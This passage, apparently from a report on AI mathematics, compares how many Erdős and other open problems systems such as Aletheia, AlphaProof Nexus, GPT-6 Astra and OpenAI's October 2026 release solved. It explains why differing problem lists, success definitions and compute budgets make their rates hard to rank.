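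Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems on the list by 29 October. Many of these solutions were among the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October, which covered 372 open problems across mathematics. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

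This time OpenAI did give the number of problems attempted, about 4,000. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and that 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Liu reports that OSVerify, an AI agent for checking proofs, found mistakes in 11 of the manuscripts. As with Aletheia's answers, people had to read the proofs that had no Lean version.

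### Comparing the success rates

| Run | Solved | Rate | What the total counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, December 2025 | 4 of 700 | 0.6% | Every problem then listed as open |
| AlphaProof Nexus, May 2026 | 9 of 353 | 2.5% | Lean statements, including parts and variants of problems |
| GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Erdős | 2 of 68 | 2.9% | Conjectures that Bloom chose as hard and interesting |
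| OpenAI's October 2026 release | 372 of about 4,000 | 9% | Open problems from across mathematics |

The results in the table can't be ranked fairly, mainly because the lists of problems are so different. Aletheia's 700 included many problems that nobody had seriously tried, and AlphaProof Nexus attempted the problems that volunteers and Google DeepMind staff had written in Lean. Bloom deliberately left out the easy problems. GPT-6 Astra's 2.9% on Bloom's list is therefore a much stronger result than 2.5% or even 9% on a mixed list, and its rate on Aletheia's 700 would surely have been higher.

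The runs also differ in what counts as a success. Aletheia's success rate is 0.6% for new answers, 1.9% with the nine older solutions included, and 0.3% for problems it was the first to solve completely. AlphaProof Nexus gets credit for each part of a problem. OpenAI's count of 372 includes special cases, and OpenAI classes about 6% of the problems it tried as fully solved.

Every run probably missed some correct proofs. Aletheia's filter may have rejected some. On FrontierMath Erdős, a model may have the right argument and still fail because it would first have to prove a theorem that Lean's library lacks.

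The score also depends on the budget. GPT-6 Astra disproved Problem 1 during the benchmark run, but this cost $405, slightly over the budget, so the result did not count. Including it would have made the score 4.4%. The additional attempts brought the total to five of 68, or 7%, for more than $220,000 of computing.

The cost of a solution also depends on whether one counts the failures. GPT-6 Astra's two successes cost $218 and $247, but the whole benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solved problem. The few hundred dollars per problem that Tsoukalas and colleagues report likewise excludes the search through the other 344 statements.

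Comparing systems directly requires giving them the same problems. Tsoukalas and colleagues did this for the nine statements their agent had proved, and found that a much simpler agent, with only a language model and Lean, could prove all nine. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) tested a newer prover, h1, on six of them. The prover solved five and failed on Problem 125 because Lean ran out of time. Both tests used only problems that AlphaProof Nexus had already solved, so they have the same bias as the test of Deep Think on Aletheia's 13. FrontierMath Erdős avoids this bias because Bloom chose the problems before any model had solved them.
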